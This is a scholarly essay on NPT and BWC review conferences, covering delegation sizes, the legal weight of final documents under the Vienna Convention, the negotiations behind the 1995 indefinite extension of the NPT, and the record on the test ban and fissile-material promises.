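Many parties do not attend. The 1975 final document lists 58 parties as participants, out of the 97 that the treaty had by the end of that year. One of the 58, Iraq, attended only as an observer, at its own request. Forty-six states spoke in the general debate, including a few that had signed but not yet ratified. In 2026 the conference accepted the credentials of 131 parties, a little over two-thirds of the membership, and added a few latecomers on the last day.

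Delegation size varies far more than attendance. Onderco counted the delegates each country registered at every conference from 1975 to 2015 and found a median of two to four, depending on the year. In 2015 Russia sent 45 people, Japan 42, Germany 33 and Brazil nine, although Onderco considers Germany and Brazil comparable in nuclear technology and interest in the subject.

Onderco then used a statistical model that controls for wealth and democracy to test what explains these differences. Compared with countries that had no nuclear programme, countries with civilian nuclear power sent delegations 69 percent larger, countries that had once pursued nuclear weapons 138 percent larger, and nuclear-weapon states 426 percent larger. Richer countries also sent more people. By his count, 118 of the treaty's members have no nuclear infrastructure and are outside the richest quarter.

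Delegation size matters because the meetings overlap. Three main committees and three subsidiary bodies may be in session at about the same time as regional groups and the president's private consultations, and a delegation of three cannot attend them all. Onderco bases his claim that small delegations lose arguments on studies of climate talks, where countries with larger delegations did better at getting what they wanted. His own figures do not show this directly, and some governments may send two people because they do not care very much. He also found that larger delegations brought their countries no extra technical aid from the IAEA.

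One of Onderco's results does suggest that frustration played a part. Countries that stayed away from the 2017 talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons had on average sent three or four more diplomats to each NPT conference since 1995 than the countries that took part, often about double given the usual size of a delegation. Onderco interprets the ban treaty as an attempt by states with little presence at the reviews to find a better place to raise their grievances. In Hirschman's terms this is a partial exit, because nearly all of these states stayed in the NPT. Shortage of staff can only be part of the explanation, though, since Brazil and New Zealand, two of the ban treaty's leading supporters, have capable foreign ministries.

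Small delegations cope by working in groups. Onderco (2019), in *Collaboration Networks in Conference Diplomacy*, describes overlapping coalitions, some formal, such as the Non-Aligned Movement and the European Union, and others formed for a single purpose. A group lets a country with two diplomats sign a detailed working paper that it could not have written. But the paper has to suit all the members, and the few who draft it decide what goes in. Submitting papers is easy in any case. UNODA (2026) lists working papers numbered up to 71 for the 2026 conference, and 86 parties supported one of them, a statement on North Korea.

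Financial support can also widen participation. The nuclear-weapon states pay 55 percent of the costs of the NPT's meetings, including 32.82 percent from the United States and 0.91 percent from China. This keeps poorer states' contributions low but does not cover their diplomats' flights or a month's stay in New York. The BWC has a sponsorship programme for such costs. Thirty-three experts from developing countries attended its August 2026 session with money from Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the European Union. The chair of the NPT's 2023 working group recommended financial help for states that need it, but the parties have not adopted the idea.

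### How later agreement affects a treaty's meaning

A review conference cannot amend the NPT or the BWC, but a final document can still have legal effect through the rules on interpretation.

Those rules are in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. An interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Under paragraph 3, the interpreter must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about how to interpret or apply the treaty, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. The Vienna Convention was concluded after the NPT, and the United States and France have never joined it. The rules in Article 31 still apply, because they reflect customary law, which does not depend on signature.

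In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished a set of conclusions on how to use paragraph 3. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) took note of them and annexed the text. Conclusion 11 deals with conferences of the parties to a treaty and makes three points:

1. It covers meetings at which the parties review or implement a treaty, unless they are acting as members of an organ of an international organisation.
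2. The legal effect of a decision depends mainly on the treaty and on any rules of procedure that apply. A decision may embody a later agreement under Article 31 or give rise to later practice. Often it only offers the parties a range of practical options for carrying out the treaty.
3. A decision counts as a later agreement or practice under Article 31 to the extent that it expresses "agreement in substance" between the parties on interpretation. The form of the decision and the way the conference adopted it, including by consensus, do not matter.

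A text can have legal weight even if it has a modest title such as "final declaration". But consensus only means that nobody formally objected, and a delegation may keep quiet about a sentence it does not accept. The parties adopted the final declaration of 1975 by consensus, yet several delegations attached statements of how they interpreted it. Anyone citing such a document has to show that the parties actually agreed on the point in question.

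Under Conclusion 10 of the same text, an interpreter must take an agreement into account even if it is not legally binding. Under Conclusion 7, the parties to a later agreement are presumed to have meant to interpret the treaty, not to change it. A political document can therefore settle what a vague article means, but it becomes much less useful the further it moves from the article's words.

A text adopted by a two-thirds majority would also have little legal weight, because Article 31 refers to agreement between the parties, which means all of them. Even a text adopted by consensus may not show that all parties agree, since a third of the NPT's members may be absent. Their later silence can be evidence that they accept the decision, but it is weaker evidence than a vote or a speech.

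### The biological ban on use

The clearest example of interpretation by conference comes from the BWC. Article I has no ban on using biological weapons, although Britain had wanted one. The drafters left the subject to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids their use in war. But many governments had joined the Protocol on the condition that they could retaliate in kind.

In 1996 Iran, which had not drafted the Convention, formally proposed amending its title and Article I to mention use. The amendment would have bound only the states that accepted it and might have suggested that the others were free to use these weapons. The fourth review conference, held that year, instead described any use of biological agents or toxins that is inconsistent with peaceful or protective purposes as "effectively a violation of Article I" in its final declaration. Later conferences have repeated this.

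The declaration fits Conclusion 11 well. It names an article and specifies conduct that would breach it, so it is plainly about interpretation. It also stays close to the text, since a state can hardly use a biological weapon without first making, acquiring or keeping one, and the preamble already expresses the parties' determination to exclude the possibility of use. The parties adopted the declaration by consensus, and no government has since claimed that the Convention permits use. An argument today that Article I allows the use of biological weapons would be very weak.

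The result is less impressive as evidence that non-drafting states have a voice. It closed a gap that Iran and others cared about, without ratification, but the drafting powers conceded almost nothing because they had already given up the weapons and had no reason to defend a right to use them.

### Whether NPT final documents bind

The dispute over the NPT is harder because its final documents call for actions that the nuclear-weapon states may not want to take. Carlton Stoiber (2003), in *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents, 1975–2000*, reports that Cuba's representative maintained at the 2003 preparatory committee that certain language in the 2000 final document bound all the parties. The American representative replied that the United States did not consider itself bound by every statement in the document.

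The structure of the treaty favours the American view. The parties deliberately made amendment difficult and subject to ratification, so it would be odd if a conference could create the same duties in four weeks without any parliament seeing them. Most of the disarmament commitments also do not define any word in Article VI. They are promises to take particular steps, such as bringing a test ban into force, and in the language of Conclusion 11 they look more like practical options for carrying out the article. On this reading the commitments are politically binding. Other states can expect a government to honour them and can criticise it if it does not, but the government would not be breaking treaty law.

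Non-nuclear states reply that the nuclear-weapon states joined the consensus and should not be able to pick out the sentences they like afterwards. In its 2024 statement, the non-aligned group listed disarmament commitments from 1995 together with Article VI among the obligations that the nuclear-weapon states had taken on. A group of other non-nuclear states was more cautious in a working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). It held that past conference commitments remain valid and that the parties should carry them out in full, which does not settle whether the commitments are law. The NPT Review Conference's *Draft Report of MC I*, a committee text of 2022, called the treaty's own obligations "legally binding" but referred to the "continued validity" of what the conferences had agreed.

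Lawyers disagree about the legal weight of conference decisions. Stoiber thinks that consensus language has at least some legal effect if it qualifies as a later agreement or practice, and that it should stand as the parties' interpretation until a similar document revises it. Daniel Joyner has argued that the conferences can provide evidence of customary law. Mika Hayashi used the Commission's 2018 work to test the final documents that refer to Article VI, and concluded that they do not meet the conditions for a later agreement on what the article means.

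Hayashi's view seems right for most of the specific steps, but less certain for a few general sentences. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states undertook to eliminate their arsenals totally, in a passage that mentions Article VI. That comes much closer to an agreement on the article's purpose. It would support an argument that Article VI requires negotiations aimed at elimination and not only at reductions, though it would not set a date.

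Parties sometimes treat old conference texts as carefully as a treaty. At the BWC talks in August 2026, delegates had to work out whether a request from the 2011 review conference to report "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years. They compared the six official language versions and found that only the English was ambiguous. The drafters of the 2026 NPT text tried to give it firmer standing. Elbahtimy notes in *One Day To Go* that the third revision was no longer written as a declaration and instead had the parties "decide to" act, citing the review clause and a 1995 decision. The verb would have helped show that the parties were serious about the commitments, but under Conclusion 11 the text's effect would still have depended on the substance of their agreement.

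Non-nuclear states might not welcome the consequences if final documents were legally binding. Article III ties their inspections to the IAEA's "safeguards system", and in 1997 the agency drew up stricter inspection rules, the Additional Protocol, which states may accept or decline. Stoiber points out that a final document could declare these rules part of the safeguards system, and that such a declaration would have legal effect. The attempt would be risky for its supporters, since a failure to reach consensus could count as evidence against their interpretation. Any state that resists the Additional Protocol therefore has a reason to want final documents to be political commitments rather than legal ones.

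The NPT has no clause that sends disputes about the status of past commitments to a court. The parties mostly take them up at the next review conference, where a government accused of ignoring a commitment can block any text that records the accusation.

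## The 1995 decision to make the NPT permanent

In 1995 the NPT's first twenty-five years had just run out, and under Article X.2 the parties had to decide how long the treaty would continue. The decision needed a majority of all 178 parties, including any that did not attend, so it took 90 votes and no state had a veto. The nuclear-weapon states had more at stake than at an ordinary review conference. When one of those fails, the treaty carries on as before and they lose little.

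Extending the treaty required a majority of its parties, and the nuclear-weapon states could not find the necessary 90 votes among their allies. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005) puts the Western group at about 25 states, the Eastern group at about 20 and the non-aligned group at more than 100. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, presided over the conference. Thomas Graham, who ran the American campaign for the extension, later wrote that no option could have won against coordinated non-aligned opposition. The majority requirement gave the non-drafting states more power than any other rule in the treaty.

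The non-nuclear states could not use all of their leverage. Few of them wanted the NPT to end, since it restrained their neighbours as well as themselves. Article X.2 has no default rule, so it was also unclear what would happen if no option reached 90 votes. Some analysts feared a "hung conference" that would put the whole treaty in doubt. Graham had argued in 1989 that the treaty would stay in force until the parties agreed otherwise, as Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025) point out in *A subtle call to greatness*. If Graham was right, a deadlock would have given Washington most of what it wanted.

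### The options and who backed them

Governments and lawyers turned the wording of Article X.2 into at least five proposals.

| Option | How it would have worked | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite | The treaty becomes permanent, with no further vote | The United States, Russia, Britain, France and their allies; Canada gathered the sponsors |
| Indefinite, with goals attached | The treaty becomes permanent, and the same decision lists steps on disarmament and other matters | Mexico |
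| One fixed period | The treaty runs for a set number of years and then ends | Nigeria |
| Rolling periods, automatic | A new 25-year period begins unless a majority votes against it | Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states |
| Rolling periods, by vote | A new period begins only if a majority votes for it | Venezuela, in a version with a second extension conference; South Africa considered it and then dropped it |

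Other states were less definite. China asked only for a "smooth" extension. According to the Acronym Institute's *Reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1998), about 25 non-aligned states preferred a shorter or renewable term but never agreed on one version. Egypt and several other Arab states cared less about the length than about Israel, which had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. Dhanapala preferred the automatic rolling extension, although as president he did not campaign for it.

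### Filling the seats

Supporters of a permanent treaty worried early on about low attendance. Craig and colleagues report that only 84 of the 140 parties attended the 1990 conference in Geneva. Two American specialists, Charles Van Doren and George Bunn, warned that with a similar turnout in 1995, an extension would need the votes of about three-quarters of the states present. On the 1990 figures, the share would have been even higher, because a majority of all parties meant 71 of the 84 present.

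The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed moving the conference to New York, where many more small states have permanent missions. American officials expected most of the states that had stayed away in 1990 to support them, and thought opponents would find it harder to resist in person. The preparatory committee accepted the move in May 1993. The United States also encouraged new states to join the treaty in time to vote, and its Department of Energy paid for a representative of Palau to fly in. Of the 178 parties, 175 came. Dozens of small states that had rarely taken part in review conferences attended, largely because the United States, which had helped draft the treaty, wanted their votes.

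The non-aligned states fought for voting rules that would protect them. They feared that supporters of a permanent treaty would call a vote in the first week, before anyone had reviewed the nuclear powers' record. They insisted that the review come first and that the conference vote on all the proposals together. Under a scheme from Indonesia, if no proposal won a majority, the conference would drop the one with the fewest votes and vote again. The non-aligned states also wanted a secret ballot, so that a small state could vote as it liked without being punished for it, while the Western and Eastern groups wanted an open one. The parties never settled this, and the UN secretariat prepared for both.

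The nuclear powers made some concessions before the conference opened. The non-aligned states had wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests since the 1960s, and the 1990 conference had broken down over it. In the test-ban talks under way in Geneva, the United States gave up its demand for an easy exit after ten years, and Britain and France gave up their claim to test in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April 1995, six days before the opening, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 984, which updated the nuclear powers' assurances to states without nuclear weapons. The non-aligned states had asked for these assurances to be a treaty obligation, and they still were not. Dhanapala and Rydell find no significant movement on any other issue and describe the approach as a lowest-cost strategy.

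### South Africa's change of course

South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, after dismantling its small nuclear arsenal, and the Non-Aligned Movement in 1994. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026) describes how the country reached its position on extending the treaty. Jean du Preez was the foreign ministry's desk officer for the treaty at the time. In January 1995 his colleague Peter Goosen presented a legal paper on the extension options, which included rolling periods with a vote before each one. Other delegations took this for South African policy, but South Africa had not yet set one. The ministry made its first recommendation in February, for periods of 15 years.

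The South African government settled the matter at a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, preferred a limited extension, and his adviser Abdul Minty argued for a single fixed period, in line with the Non-Aligned Movement. The deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, overruled them. He held that freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation was comparable to a basic human right, and that the treaty was too important to put at risk. South Africa would support a permanent treaty without conditions, but would base its support on a set of principles with moral weight. Goosen and du Preez wrote the first draft of the principles overnight.

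Nzo presented the proposal in New York on 19 April, after members of his own delegation had tried until the last moment to get it changed. The principles covered subjects such as safeguards, a test ban, cuts in arsenals and access to peaceful nuclear technology. They would serve as a "yardstick" for measuring what the parties had done, without amending the treaty. He also proposed a committee to look for ways of strengthening the reviews. Until then, governments that wanted to hold the nuclear powers to account had mostly favoured extending the treaty for a shorter term. South Africa offered them another way to do this that the United States could accept.

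Sources disagree on whether Washington pushed South Africa into this. President Clinton and the retired general Colin Powell had both written to Nelson Mandela in February, asking for his support. ACRONYM Reports lists American and Western pressure among the reasons for the change, along with the failure to unite other non-aligned states around a rolling extension. Du Preez, who was eventually given both letters to handle, maintains that they had no direct influence and that later conversations with South African and American officials turned up no evidence of it. He has an obvious interest in that version. Still, the delegation went against the wishes of Washington and its allies on some points, refusing to sign Canada's list of sponsors and opposing a vote on the extension.

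### Three drafts and a private negotiation

Of the 116 governments that spoke in the general debate, Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, count about 80 that favoured a permanent treaty in some form, ten that were against and seven that supported alternatives. Dhanapala then consulted the governments that had not stated a position. He concluded that a majority supported indefinite extension, that many of these states also wanted much more done on disarmament, and that most would rather avoid a vote.

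The opposition had its last chance to unite on 25–27 April, when non-aligned ministers met at Bandung in Indonesia. They failed to agree, partly because South Africa and Benin argued for a permanent treaty. Canada, meanwhile, was collecting signatures for a short resolution that extended the treaty indefinitely and did nothing else. When the deadline for proposals came on 5 May, the conference had three:

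1. Canada's had 103 sponsors by Rauf and Johnson's count, including a good number of non-aligned states.
2. Mexico's also made the treaty permanent, but urged the nuclear powers to take a series of steps, among them an end to all production of nuclear weapons.
3. Indonesia's, with ten other non-aligned states, provided for automatic 25-year periods and for review conferences that would set specific objectives.

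Most of the bargaining took place in private consultations that Dhanapala began with 25 states in the second week. He chose the five nuclear-weapon states, the coordinators of the regional groups, the main conference officers and some others whose views he thought he needed, such as Egypt, Iran, Mexico and South Africa. The other 150 delegations depended on the coordinators to report back to them, though the 25 did include the strongest critics of a permanent treaty.

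The group worked from a South African draft of the principles, which went through eleven versions. Germany and Indonesia each contributed a paper on the review process, and Indonesia's list of disarmament objectives ended up in the principles. On 5 May the Indonesian foreign minister, Ali Alatas, urged Dhanapala to link the documents with cross-references. On 8 May, with three drafts before the conference and no consensus on any of them, Dhanapala put off a vote for 48 hours and presented his own package.

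The sentence on extension was the hardest to settle. In Dhanapala's draft of 7 May, the conference decided "by consensus" that a majority existed for making the treaty permanent. He removed "by consensus" because some governments did not want to seem part of a consensus for permanence. The final text treats the majority as a fact and concludes that the treaty is therefore permanent. Indonesia or Iran could let this pass without endorsing a permanent treaty, since they had to concede only that Canada had counted a majority correctly.

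### The Arab states' resolution

The package was nearly complete when the Arab states held it up. Egypt had told the United States in 1994 that it would not support even a long extension unless Israel first took a concrete step towards joining the treaty. Meetings between the two countries' presidents and foreign ministers had barely changed Egypt's position. On 9 May, fourteen Arab states submitted a resolution that expressed deep concern about Israel's uninspected nuclear facilities and called on Israel to join without delay.

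The United States refused to let the conference single out Israel, arguing that this might damage the Middle East peace process. The sides negotiated without Dhanapala until they reached a stalemate, and then Egypt's ambassador, Nabil el-Araby, asked him to help resolve it. He borrowed wording from one of the main committees. It called on states outside the treaty to join but did not name them. The Arab sponsors refused to sponsor this milder version. Dhanapala then asked Graham whether the three depositary governments, the United States, Russia and Britain, would sponsor it, and they agreed. Iran delayed the final session for nearly two hours over a reference to the peace process.

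The Arab states came to the conference with a demand about Israel, which could not be outvoted there because it was not a party to the treaty. They accepted a weaker promise in return for having the treaty's three depositaries sponsor it. Dhanapala and Rydell doubt that the conference would have adopted the extension without a vote if this question had stayed open.

### What the parties adopted

On 11 May the parties adopted the three decisions one after another, and then the resolution, all without a vote.

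Decision 1 strengthens the review process by setting up the present cycle of preparatory meetings before each conference. These meetings were once mainly procedural, but they are now to consider ways to promote full implementation of the treaty and universal membership, and to make recommendations. Review conferences are to "look forward as well as back", judging the past five years and identifying where the parties should seek further progress. The conferences can set up subsidiary bodies for particular subjects.

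Decision 2 contains the principles and objectives, twenty paragraphs on seven topics. The paragraph on disarmament has three goals:

- The parties should complete a comprehensive test-ban treaty no later than 1996.
- Negotiations on a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons should begin immediately and finish early.
- The nuclear-weapon states should pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with their elimination as the ultimate goal.

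Elsewhere in Decision 2, the parties encourage new nuclear-weapon-free zones by 2000. They state that further assurances to non-nuclear states could take the form of a binding agreement. They also make inspection of all a country's nuclear activities a condition for new supplies of nuclear material, a requirement aimed mainly at India, Israel and Pakistan.

Decision 3 provides that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely" because a majority of the parties favours this. The decision's preamble refers to the other two decisions.

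In the Middle East resolution, the parties call on all states in the region that have not joined the treaty, "without exception", to join as soon as possible and to accept international inspection of their nuclear facilities. They also call for practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems.

These texts differ in legal status. Dhanapala described Decision 3 as legally binding and the other two as politically binding. Rauf and Johnson write that the conference adopted all three under Article X.2 and so made them binding on every party, but that article covers only the treaty's duration, so Dhanapala's description fits it better. Many states have also argued that the extension was conditional on the first two decisions, because the parties adopted those first. The nuclear-weapon states and their allies treat each decision as independent.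 The wording of Decision 3 favours their view, because it gives only one ground for the extension, the existence of a majority, and sets out no consequence if a party breaks its promises.

### A real compromise

Dhanapala and his supporters regard the package as a fair exchange. Christopher Westdal, a Canadian ambassador who had helped to organise the majority, called it "permanence with accountability". The best evidence for this reading is that the majority could have voted for permanence alone on 10 May, since Canada's draft had more than enough sponsors. The conference did not adopt that draft, and the majority agreed instead to a test ban with a date, a programme of action on disarmament, and a review process with more time and a wider task. Dhanapala and Rydell credit the non-aligned group with all of this, and argue that the yardsticks gave the group back some of the leverage it had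 lost. Graham wrote afterwards that failing to meet the principles, especially on cuts in nuclear weapons, would endanger the treaty's permanent status.

Rauf and Johnson add that both sides entered the private talks wanting an agreement. The nuclear powers thought new language on disarmament would make the extension easier to get. Most non-aligned leaders could see they were going to lose on duration, and the South African proposal was their only remaining hope of leverage. Neither account comes from a neutral observer, since Dhanapala was defending his own conference and Tariq Rauf had been on the Canadian delegation. But Rauf and Johnson acknowledge that adopting a text without a vote can save face when a majority is inevitable.

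The non-aligned states got something on nearly every subject they raised, usually in a form that left the nuclear powers to decide how and when to act. In a paper of 21 April, Mexico had asked for review conferences to set goals with specific time-frames, and for a mechanism to hold negotiations between conferences. The parties adopted one deadline, for the test ban, and extra meetings of a preparatory committee that could only make recommendations. They dropped South Africa's proposed review committee and Mexico's call to end the production of nuclear weapons.

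The test ban is the hardest part to judge as a success for voice. The non-aligned states had campaigned for it for decades against American and British resistance, but by 1995 the nuclear powers had their own reasons to want it. According to Craig and colleagues, they had done enough tests to maintain their arsenals for the foreseeable future, so a ban would mainly hinder newcomers. The 1996 date was a gain for the non-aligned states, but the United States already shared their goal of a ban.

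### The work of American networks

In *Networked Nonproliferation*, Michal Onderco explains how a majority formed for making the treaty permanent. Most parties had at first opposed an indefinite extension, and most experts expected a limited one. Onderco argues that even a superpower cannot get its way by coercion or persuasion alone, and that the United States succeeded because it was at the centre of diplomatic, trade and military networks. Through them it could recruit allies to lobby on its behalf, make offers to undecided governments, divide the opposition and win over some opponents.

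Canada collected the signatures in favor of making the treaty permanent, which was easier for many non-aligned governments to accept than an American list would have been. Westdal described a strategy of finding the "salient peaks" of non-aligned opposition and the "fertile valleys" where support might grow, then isolating the critics. Goosen and a Canadian official, Sven Jurschewsky, kept each other informed in private throughout the conference while their delegations disagreed in public over Canada's list.

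But networks do not explain everything. Egypt was one of Washington's closest partners in the Arab world, yet it held out until the last days, when the United States agreed to sponsor a resolution it would not otherwise have proposed. If du Preez is right, a domestic argument about human rights mattered more to South Africa than any message from abroad. Some governments had also changed their minds for their own reasons. Italy had pressed for a time limit in the 1960s, but it told the conference that the main danger was now the spread of nuclear weapons to more states and possibly to terrorists, so it could support a permanent treaty. This resembles the learning in Koremenos's model.

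### A face-saving exercise

Craig and colleagues think that both explanations overlook the obvious one, that the United States was the only superpower after the Cold War. Its influence in networks was a by-product of that. Governments that could once have turned to Moscow if Washington pressed them too hard no longer had that option. On this reading, the United States won an indefinite and unconditional extension, which the two superpowers together had failed to obtain in 1968, and gave up almost nothing for it. The package let the losing side accept the result without admitting defeat, but its promises on disarmament were neither binding nor enforceable, its Middle East resolution was directed mainly at a state outside the treaty, and its new review process could not compel anyone to do anything.

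They also argue that if the United States had seen non-proliferation simply as a benefit to everyone, it could have secured the extension easily by accepting a firm commitment to disarm. Instead, it refused and put pressure on individual governments. Shortly before the conference, the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, publicly recalled that an American aid package had saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Senior officials responsible for each region came to New York to speak to delegates. Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, resigned in the last week in protest at his government's change of position, which he blamed on outside pressure. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who had led the campaign for disarmament, thought that the world had "squandered a unique opportunity". Afterwards an American official boasted that the American campaign had helped to kill the Non-Aligned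 Movement.

Craig and colleagues' account is persuasive about the value of the promises, but less so about how the United States obtained its majority. They write that Washington outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states, but some 80 governments had publicly backed a permanent treaty in the general debate, and no alternative had more than eleven sponsors. Rauf and Johnson accept that the pressure was heavy, but think most states had already concluded that a permanent treaty, or something like a rolling one, served their own security. In their view, many of the approaches to foreign capitals only irritated governments that had already made up their minds. It is also hard to see why the United States would have sponsored the Middle East resolution if its dominance had been as complete as Craig and colleagues suggest.

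### What the votes were worth

The three readings depend partly on whether Canada's draft would have won a vote. If it would have, the nuclear-weapon states needed the package only to avoid a public division, and the non-drafting states could demand only as much as the nuclear-weapon states would concede to avoid one. If it would have lost, the nuclear-weapon states needed the package to make the treaty permanent, and the non-drafting states settled for little in return.

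Du Preez doubts that Canada had the votes. Several delegations told the South Africans privately that they had signed Canada's resolution without instructions from their governments. Two advocacy groups that went through the speeches found only 63 to 73 states in favour of an unconditional permanent treaty, and about 92 that preferred something else or had not decided. Du Preez suggests that, because the list of sponsors was not public, many of them would have voted differently. But according to Rauf and Johnson, a delegate read the list out in a plenary session on 5 May. After that, a sponsor would have found it embarrassing to vote against its own resolution in an open ballot. In a secret ballot, sponsors could have done so without that embarrassment. Canada had 13 more sponsors than it needed, so losing 14 would have put the result in doubt unless states that had not signed made up the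 difference. Dhanapala thought that Mexico's draft would have attracted many of Canada's sponsors, and did not regard the outcome of a vote as certain.

Canada's proposal to make the treaty permanent would probably have passed in an open vote, but might have failed in a secret one. That uncertainty gave the non-aligned states some leverage, and it probably explains why the nuclear powers negotiated at all after they had a majority on paper. The leverage was limited because the non-aligned states had not agreed on an alternative, and a threat to vote against a permanent treaty carries little weight if the governments making it would then vote for different options.

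### Leverage that worked only once

The extension also took effect immediately and permanently, while the disarmament promises made in exchange concerned future action. The parties could not take the extension back if the nuclear powers failed to keep those promises. The test-ban talks did finish in 1996, for example, but the resulting treaty has never entered into force. A government in the position of the non-drafting states would normally want to hold back part of what it was offering until the other side had delivered. Article X.2 allowed this through a fixed or rolling period, but the parties chose an indefinite extension, the only option that did not.

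After extending the treaty and strengthening the review process, the conference still had to finish its review of the previous five years. The committee on disarmament had been deadlocked for weeks, partly because the main delegations had moved their senior diplomats into Dhanapala's private talks. On 12 May Dhanapala tried to save a final declaration. One proposal was to reuse the disarmament wording that everyone had accepted in Decision 2 the day before, but both sides rejected it. Rauf and Johnson report that Britain and France in particular were satisfied with the extension and reluctant to compromise further, while some non-aligned governments felt that the nuclear powers had already pushed them too far. The conference ended without completing the review.

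At the first preparatory meeting under the new rules, in 1997, the nuclear-weapon states argued for a narrow role for the process they had just agreed to strengthen. Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston, saw little or no place in it for concrete recommendations, and the non-nuclear states, including Western allies, united against him. ACRONYM Reports, written after two more years of such meetings, describes nuclear-weapon states that seem to regret having agreed to so much. They had made concessions on testing and security assurances in the months before the vote, when the threat of the treaty's expiry was close, and their willingness to make more faded soon after that threat had gone. This does not prove that they would have behaved better if the threat had remained, since it had existed since 1970 and had not prevented the arms race of the early 1980s.

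A rolling extension would have preserved the non-nuclear states' bargaining power, at some risk to the treaty. Du Preez points out that the parties would have had to agree on another period at the conference due in 2020, which met in 2022 and failed. He thinks that agreement might have been impossible, though he only speculates about what would have followed, and he believes the treaty's future depends on the parties' commitment, whatever its term. His example is an argument against periods that need a majority vote to begin, but not against Indonesia's version, in which the treaty would have continued unless a majority voted to stop it. Under that version, a deadlock in 2022 would have left the NPT in force, and the non-nuclear states would still have had a vote to bargain with every 25 years.

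Indonesia's version was also closest to Dhanapala's preference. It failed mainly because its supporters, who had been divided between fixed and rolling terms, settled on 25-year periods only at Bandung, when the conference was already in its second week and Canada's list was filling up. Rauf and Johnson think it might have won wider support if the non-aligned leaders had proposed it months earlier. Without it, a dissatisfied party's only way out was withdrawal, which Dhanapala and Rydell describe as the nightmare that could follow if the nuclear powers kept neglecting their side of the bargain.

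## What NPT reviews promised, and what was kept

The parties have reviewed the NPT eleven times. They agreed on a final document in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. In 1995 they made the treaty permanent but never finished the review, and the other six conferences ended without agreement on substance. Stoiber explains the results up to 2000, and *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) explains the three most recent failures.

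| Year | Outcome | Main dispute | Who stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration | Non-aligned demands for binding steps on nuclear tests and arms cuts | Nobody in the end, though several states attached their own interpretations |
| 1980 | No agreement | Lack of progress on disarmament | The nuclear powers and the non-aligned states, who could not settle the text on Article VI |
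| 1985 | Final declaration | A test ban | Nobody; the text recorded the minority view of the United States and Britain |
| 1990 | No agreement | A test ban and security assurances | Mexico, which held out for a test ban, and the United States, which refused one |
| 1995 | Treaty made permanent; no final declaration | The nuclear powers' disarmament record | Britain, France and some non-aligned states |
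| 2000 | Final document with 13 disarmament steps | Disarmament; Iraq's compliance | Nobody in the end |
| 2005 | No agreement | The agenda, and whether earlier promises still counted | The United States, Egypt and Iran |
| 2010 | Plan of 64 actions; no agreed assessment of the past | Disarmament deadlines; the Middle East | Nobody blocked the plan |
| 2015 | No agreement | A conference on a Middle East zone | The United States, with British and Canadian support |
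| 2022 | No agreement | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant | Russia |
| 2026 | No agreement | A paragraph on Iran | Iran and the United States, though neither had to object formally |

By a rough count, the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) rejected the text, or refused the concession that would have saved it, at six of the seven conferences that failed to complete a review. Non-drafting states did so at five. The drafting powers have blocked slightly more often over the whole period and clearly more often since 2000. At least one of them objected at each of the four failures since then, and in 2015 and 2022 that objection was decisive. Most deadlocks have two sides, however, and Stoiber considers it fruitless to assign blame for them.

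States' reasons for blocking a final document have changed. In 1980 the conference president, Ismat Kittani of Iraq, reported almost complete unanimity on safeguards, peaceful uses and universal membership. The parties reached no comparable agreement on disarmament, and the non-aligned states let the conference fail. Mexico did much the same in 1990. These governments gave up a document they mostly liked in the hope of getting a better one. Russia in 2022 and Iran in 2026 wanted to keep criticism of themselves out of the text, and their objections had little to do with what non-nuclear states were asking for.

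### The test ban

The test ban has gone further than any other promise the parties made at a review. The 1995 package set a deadline of 1996, and negotiators met it. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear facilities have ratified it. According to the 2010 final document, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, 35 had ratified by then. The parties welcomed statements from Indonesia and the United States that they intended to ratify, and all five nuclear-weapon states undertook to do so "with all expediency".

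In 2010, the United States, which had helped draft the NPT, and Indonesia, which had not, both announced that they intended to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Indonesia ratified it in 2012. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 and has not voted on it again. China has signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, which brought the number of ratifications among the 44 states required for entry into force back to 35.

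The promise helped produce a long pause in testing. China and France, the last of the five to stop, carried out their final announced tests in 1996. The test-ban organisation runs a worldwide network of stations that can detect explosions, as the parties had urged in 2010. The pause now looks less secure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the United States has threatened to resume testing and has accused Russia and China of conducting tests. China replied at the 2026 conference that it was honouring its moratorium.

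### A ban on producing bomb material

In 1995 the parties promised immediate negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need. They repeated the promise in 2000 and 2010, but the negotiations have never started.

The NPT parties repeatedly assigned the job of negotiating a ban on producing fissile material for weapons to the Conference on Disarmament. The Conference works by consensus and includes India, Israel and Pakistan, which are not parties to the NPT, so a state outside the treaty could block what the parties had promised. Pakistan has been the main obstacle since 2009, because it fears that a ban would lock in India's larger stocks.

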